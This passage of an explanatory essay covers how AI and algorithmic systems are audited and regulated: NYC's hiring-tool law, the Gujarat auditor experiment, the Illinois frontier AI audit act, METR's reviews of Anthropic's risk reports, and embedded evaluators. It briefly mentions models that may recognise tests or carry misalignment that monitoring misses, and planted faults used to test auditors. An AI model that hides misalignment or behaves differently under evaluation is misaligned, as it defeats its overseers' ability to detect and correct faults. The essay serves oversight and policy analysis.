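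Lenders can direct effort towards paperwork, too. Several interviewees described preparing memos that justified a model's unequal results to the regulator instead of seriously trying to reduce them. One engineer distinguished between firms that want to find a fairer model and those that want "a credible performance" of looking for one. At another firm, a lawyer said the team often skipped statistical tests on models with ordinary inputs because it was confident it could defend them as common practice.

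Precise instructions would not necessarily solve this. Some interviewees wanted the regulator to state how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model, which would end many arguments between compliance staff and modellers. Others had used the lack of instructions to try methods that worked better than removing one input at a time. An inspector could meet both needs by specifying which result a lender must report, letting the lender choose the method, and rerunning a sample of the tests.

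### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A rule can also lead one company to leave safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a market in which one company develops a general-purpose model, such as a language model, and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as a medical assistant. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

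In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The upstream developer raises it from zero to x, at a cost of x². The downstream company then raises it to y, at a cost of (y − x)². Revenue equals y, which the two companies here split equally. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50. The upstream developer contributes because the downstream company would add only 0.25 in any case, so any safety the upstream developer adds increases revenue.

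Suppose a regulator requires the downstream company to reach a safety level of at least 0.40. The upstream developer can do nothing and rely on its partner to meet the requirement alone.

| | No rule | Downstream company must reach 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream developer's contribution | 0.25 | 0 |
| Downstream company's contribution | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Upstream developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.20 |
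| Downstream company's profit | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The rule has reduced safety by a fifth, even though the downstream company complied with it. With these costs and an equal split, any required level between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. Below that range, the upstream developer earns more by continuing to contribute. Above it, the rule raises safety because the final product has to be safer than it would have been without a rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some range of weak rules reduces safety whenever the two companies share the revenue and costs have this quadratic form.

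They also show that requirements on both companies can work much better. If the upstream developer must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. The rule makes both companies' promises credible. They could not reliably agree to this by themselves, because each would gain by cutting its own contribution after the other had promised to do its part.

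This result is theoretical, and Laufer and colleagues do not test it on real companies. They assume that penalties are strict enough to make everyone comply, so the chance of detection plays no role, and that the downstream company can make up for poor work upstream. The second assumption may be reasonable for a content filter, but a medical start-up can hardly remove a hidden fault from a model whose weights it has never seen. The practical lesson for inspectors is to check what each company contributed, as well as whether the finished product meets a low standard.

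### New York City's bias audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, puts its duties on the company that uses an AI tool. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit in the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Most employers lease these tools from vendors, which have no duties under the law. The law does not require the tool to pass the audit, because the city hoped that publicity and other discrimination laws would push employers towards fairer tools.

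Few employers published audit reports or notices. In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for these documents as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report. Most employers in the sample recruit Cornell University's students, so other industries might have different rates.

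An employer with a missing report may not have broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives to a score, so they cannot tell who is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

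The published results were also surprisingly good. Only 9 of 386 adverse impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, although nobody outside the company knows why.

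An employer with a bad result may have a financial reason to hide it. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation per day. Suppose publishing an unfavourable report creates a 10% chance of a discrimination claim that costs $10 million. The expected cost of publishing is $1 million, so the employer would lose less by withholding the report, even if it paid the maximum penalty for a year. A city could weaken this motive by making auditors send every report straight to the regulator, so that employers could no longer hide a bad result by not posting it.

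In practice, the penalty was far from certain. New York's State Comptroller reviewed the Department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The Department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the Department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

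If all 17 were real violations, the Department's detection rate was about 6%. An employer with a faulty audit would then have faced an expected penalty of at most about $32,000 a year, even if the Department had checked every employer and always imposed the maximum. This estimate is rough because some of the 17 may not have been violations, and it excludes employers that published nothing.

The Department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It plans to train staff, send complaints to the right place, and interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These changes could make inspections more likely to happen and more likely to find something, but they do not change the maximum penalty or the definition that lets employers decide whether the law covers them.

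### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The employer chooses and pays the auditor under Local Law 144, as companies do in many other industries. This can reduce the chance of detection in a way that better access cannot fix, because an auditor who finds a violation must also be willing to report it. If an auditor finds 80% of violations but reports only half of them, for fear of losing the client, d is 40%. Under the assumptions of the first example, the regulator would have to order twice as many audits.

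Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the actual levels were higher.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to a new system. In that group, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff visited a sample of the plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

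Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. This is the strongest evidence here that the design of an audit can change how the audited company behaves, because the random assignment makes other explanations unlikely. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so their main comparison cannot separate the effect of central payment from that of the repeat measurements.

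The approach may also be harder to apply to AI. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again with the same instruments, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a language model has a dangerous ability. Regulators could start with the parts of an AI audit that are easiest to repeat, such as checking whether a developer ran a test it had promised. To repeat tests of the model itself, the second team would need the same version and access as the first.

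### What this means for Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the most advanced AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the annual audits start in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to companies that earn more than $500 million a year in revenue and train models using more than 10^26 calculations.

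This scope is clearer than that of Local Law 144. Revenue and computing power do not depend on how a company describes its decisions, and the state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement. If a company on the list publishes no audit, outsiders can reasonably ask why. The duty also falls on the upstream developer, so the developer can't leave the work to its customers.

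The arrangements for hiring auditors are closer to the old system in Gujarat.

| | Local Law 144 | Gujarat experiment | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The employer | A central fund | The developer |
| What the auditor checks | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Pollution | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own safety framework |
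| Who receives the report | The public, through the employer's website | The state regulator | The public and the state, with redactions |

The Illinois Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's result. But an auditor who hopes to win next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. The state will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act, and legislators could create a similar fund to pay auditors whom the state assigns. They could also pay a second team to repeat part of a few audits each year.

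Other states are working on rules for who may act as an auditor. California has passed laws to develop standards for auditors and set up a state register, and Virginia is studying whether to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The Coalition, an advocacy group, advised on the wording of the Illinois bill. A register can keep out unqualified auditors, but a developer could still pick the most lenient auditor listed.

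The Illinois auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, including its own "frontier AI framework". This is a published set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The framework must cover ten topics, but the developer decides what to promise on each, so it could prepare for an audit by writing vaguer promises. For example, a promise to "consider" outside testing is easier to keep than a promise to give testers 20 working days with the model. Developers must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly but does not stop them from making weak promises at the start.

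Auditors will have a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid copies. This part of the Act does not mention interviews or tests of the model. An auditor could argue that a test log is necessary to check whether a promised test took place, but could less easily argue that a conversation with an engineer counts as "materials". The Act's whistleblower protections may partly fill this gap. Staff who work on the most serious risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

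A developer with an adverse audit can be penalized only if the Attorney General sues, and nobody else can enforce the Act in court. The state can get the audit report on request, but the developer may first redact it to protect things such as trade secrets and public safety. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to follow the framework and failing to have an audit.

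Because the audits are annual, p is 1. If an auditor detects and reports 80% of violations and the Attorney General always wins the maximum penalty, a developer that has not broken the Act before expects to lose $800,000 by skimping. That is too little to deter it if skimping saves $2 million. A developer that has already committed a violation expects to lose $2.4 million, which is enough to deter it. If the Attorney General sued in only half the cases, the repeat offender's expected loss would fall to $1.2 million, and it too would gain by skimping.

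For a first violation, the published report may matter more than the fine, as it seems to have done for the face-analysis companies. The developer must post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. A customer choosing between two models could compare their developers' reports if the auditors described any failures plainly enough for an outsider to understand.

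## Judging what an audit report proves

A reader who was not at the audit has to work out from the report how much the auditor could have found. The questions below are best asked in order, because details about access or methods mean little until the reader knows which claim and which version of the system they concern.

| Question | An answer that should worry the reader |
| --- | --- |
| Which claim did the auditor test? | "The model is safe", with no definition of safe |
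| On which version? | An early snapshot, or no version number |
| With what access, and for how long? | The public product, for a few days |
| By which methods? | Methods that nobody has tried on a system with a known fault |
| Who chose and paid the auditor? | The developer, which can pick someone else next year |
| What did the developer withhold? | Blacked-out passages with no description of what they contained |
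| What result would have counted as failure? | A limit that the developer set after seeing the results |

A report with some worrying answers can still be useful if the auditor states them plainly, since the reader can then allow for them.

A reader who hears that an auditor "agreed with the report" should find out which claims the auditor examined, because a single report may contain many. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there was little risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims. One is that the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low, and an auditor could check this against records of what the models did. Another is that Anthropic has considered the threats well enough, which no test of a model can settle.

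Dates help to identify which version of a system was audited. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, gives its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March. A reader in December can see that it does not cover the models those companies have built since.

The last question in the table is easy to overlook. Anthropic's August report lists a new threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Changing a threshold may improve it, but "below the threshold" can then mean different things in successive reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

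### What a clean result is worth

An audit that finds no problem doesn't prove that the system has none. A clean result makes a fault less likely, but how much less depends on how likely the audit was to find one if it existed.

Suppose 20 of every 100 models like the one under audit have a certain dangerous fault, and the audit detects it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The audit will miss the fault in 4 of the 20 faulty models. The 80 models without the fault also get clean results, so 4 of the 84 models with clean results, or about 5%, are faulty.

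| Chance that the audit finds the fault | Faulty models it misses | Models with a clean result | Share of those that are faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 of 20 | 84 | 5% |
| 40% | 12 of 20 | 92 | 13% |
| 10% | 18 of 20 | 98 | 18% |

The reader knew before the audit that 20% of such models were faulty, and the weakest audit barely changes the estimated chance that this one is. Readers seldom know an audit's detection rate, but experiments with planted faults give a rough idea. In *AuditBench*, for example, an AI agent with ordinary chat access found the planted behaviour in about a third of its audits.

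A clean report is even weaker evidence when the developer can choose which reports to publish. Suppose it hires three auditors, each with a separate 40% chance of finding the fault, and publishes only one clean report. All three will find the fault in only 6.4% of faulty models (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so the developer can produce a clean report for about 19 of the 20 faulty models. Among models with a clean published report, about 19% are then faulty, almost the same as the 20% before any audit. A reader therefore needs to know how many audits the developer commissioned and whether it had promised to publish them all.

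### The AI Assurance Levels

Auditors could make their reports easier to compare by grading their own evidence on a common scale. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which run from time-limited audits of a single system to continuous checking of a whole company. These levels are separate from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3.

| Level | Evidence and confidence | Position in January 2026 |
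| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all the most advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
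| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

No audit can yet reliably expose a company determined to deceive the auditor. Someone who relies on an AAL-1 report is therefore trusting the developer as well as the auditor. That may be acceptable for a product with modest risks, as it is with many other certificates.

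Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire. They point out that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so each finding should state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one stops being true. For instance, a finding that a filter blocks requests for help with weapons would lapse when the developer replaced the filter. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as management, at regular intervals, and carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

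Every report would state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would get more work if companies adopted the proposal. But the contributors also concede that two of their four levels can't yet be achieved, which does little to promote their organisations' services.

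### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

In its October review of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but found the report's argument for that conclusion inadequate (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and call their review "relatively lightweight". It would probably rank near the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' scale, since all the evidence about the models came from the company.

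The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Reassurance based on a model's weakness ends when a stronger model replaces it. If training had reliably given the model the intended aims, there would be more reason to hope that the same methods would work on its successor. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, so the review's verdict may not apply to the company's current models.

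Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the chance of finding the fault may have been low, in which case reassuring results would not be strong evidence. Anthropic acknowledges some of the same weaknesses. It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected.

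The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way of knowing it. Outsiders still cannot see the examples, but they now know that the examples lowered the reviewers' opinion of the monitoring. An auditor who cannot publish a piece of evidence should at least try to get permission to say whether it strengthens or weakens the conclusion that the public evidence supports.

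Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording after the company's comments but none of its conclusions. It is a good sign that Anthropic allowed such a critical review to appear. But if the review had been favourable, the veto would have made it harder to judge, because readers could not have known whether the company had blocked others.

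METR had also made this kind of criticism before. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered Anthropic's February report, the reviewers wrote that they did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one and explained how they differed, so readers could tell which version of Anthropic's argument each criticism applied to.

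### The proposal to place evaluators inside companies

A reviewer who sees only a company's own report depends on the company's choice of evidence. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not its competitors followed. He concedes in the essay that, however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

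Krywko reports that under Amodei's terms, evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI that month, though the company's later pilot with Apollo Research is more restrictive. A coalition of assessment groups called the AI Evaluator Forum responded with an open letter, whose signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists its conditions:

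- Evaluators get the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors.
- They can speak freely to the board and other governing bodies.
- They can publish their results, and the company may not coerce them or retaliate.
- Each company brings in evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

METR belongs to the coalition, so it helped write conditions for work it hoped to do. The conditions are still reasonable. For example, access to the board lets an evaluator report a finding there if the managers would prefer to ignore it.

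Critics doubt that evaluators can stay independent while working among a company's staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, shares Maurice Chiodo's worry about auditors who befriend the staff, and told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also object to the company's power over redactions. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

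Chiodo's objection goes too far, because some details would help an attacker, and few companies would give access to an evaluator who could publish anything. Edwards identifies the harder problem, which is that "proprietary" could describe almost everything an AI company knows about its own models, and the company decides what the word covers. A company that promises not to suppress unfavourable findings can still remove the evidence that would persuade a reader.

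### What happened when the evaluators arrived

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company gave six METR employees equipment and space in its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

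Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave readers a first look at how redaction works under deep access. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

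| | October review | November assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Risk from misalignment | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto it or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

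The evaluators saw far more in November, but readers could check much less of their reasoning. This is likely to happen often, because evaluators with deeper access base more of their reasoning on confidential information. On the evidence so far, Anthropic has kept its promise not to suppress conclusions, and Edwards was right to expect commercial reasons for redactions. There is also a safety argument for these redactions, since Amodei wants the whole industry to improve its models more slowly and publishing the redacted information might have sped that up.

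METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Its assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Without such a clause in the contract, readers might not be able to tell a fully supported conclusion from one whose main evidence is missing.

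Even with the gaps disclosed, METR may have misinterpreted the evidence. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Another competent team might have disagreed. The obvious remedy is to let a second evaluator see the same material and publish a separate conclusion, which is a good reason to adopt the open letter's condition of having several evaluators.

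### Whether the evaluators are independent

When the evidence is secret, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so they need to know what might influence it. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, or own shares in it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks this standard is too low and that METR is not independent enough. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude METR, since auditors who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority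 METR has over it.

METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's reports, which is some evidence that these ties don't determine its verdicts. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors have a regulator's authority. If the company can dismiss an evaluator, even an honest one may hesitate to publish something that would end the arrangement. A law could remove that worry by giving evaluators a right to stay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes both auditing and embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation.

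An evaluator's financial ties to the company it evaluates raise similar doubts. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture helps other businesses use AI, so a reader of its evaluations should ask what else the two companies do together and how much Accenture would lose if the relationship ended. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

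Anthropic has itself proposed rules against "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the most lenient evaluator. The Decoder describes a plan that would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would limit their choice through a rating and assignment system. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assigning auditors can work. Brundage and colleagues would add a body to audit the auditors and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms.

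### What the White House accord asks of assessors

On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to four layers of protection: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is only "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), though federal legislation could follow. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

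The outside assessors have to judge whether a developer's controls work. This is narrower than judging whether its models are safe, because a control can work as intended and still miss a danger it was not designed to catch. A favourable assessment under the accord therefore does not cover every risk from the model.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord does not define who is qualified to be an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is consistent with Anthropic's own summary, in which the signatories simply pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's safety controls and later assesses them. If the accord has no rule on conflicts of interest,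 the developer could count that as an independent assessment. Two signatories could then both claim to have had an outside audit when one had admitted a team for months and the other had paid a firm to read its policies.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The accord could fail similarly if each developer decides which of its controls the assessors examine.
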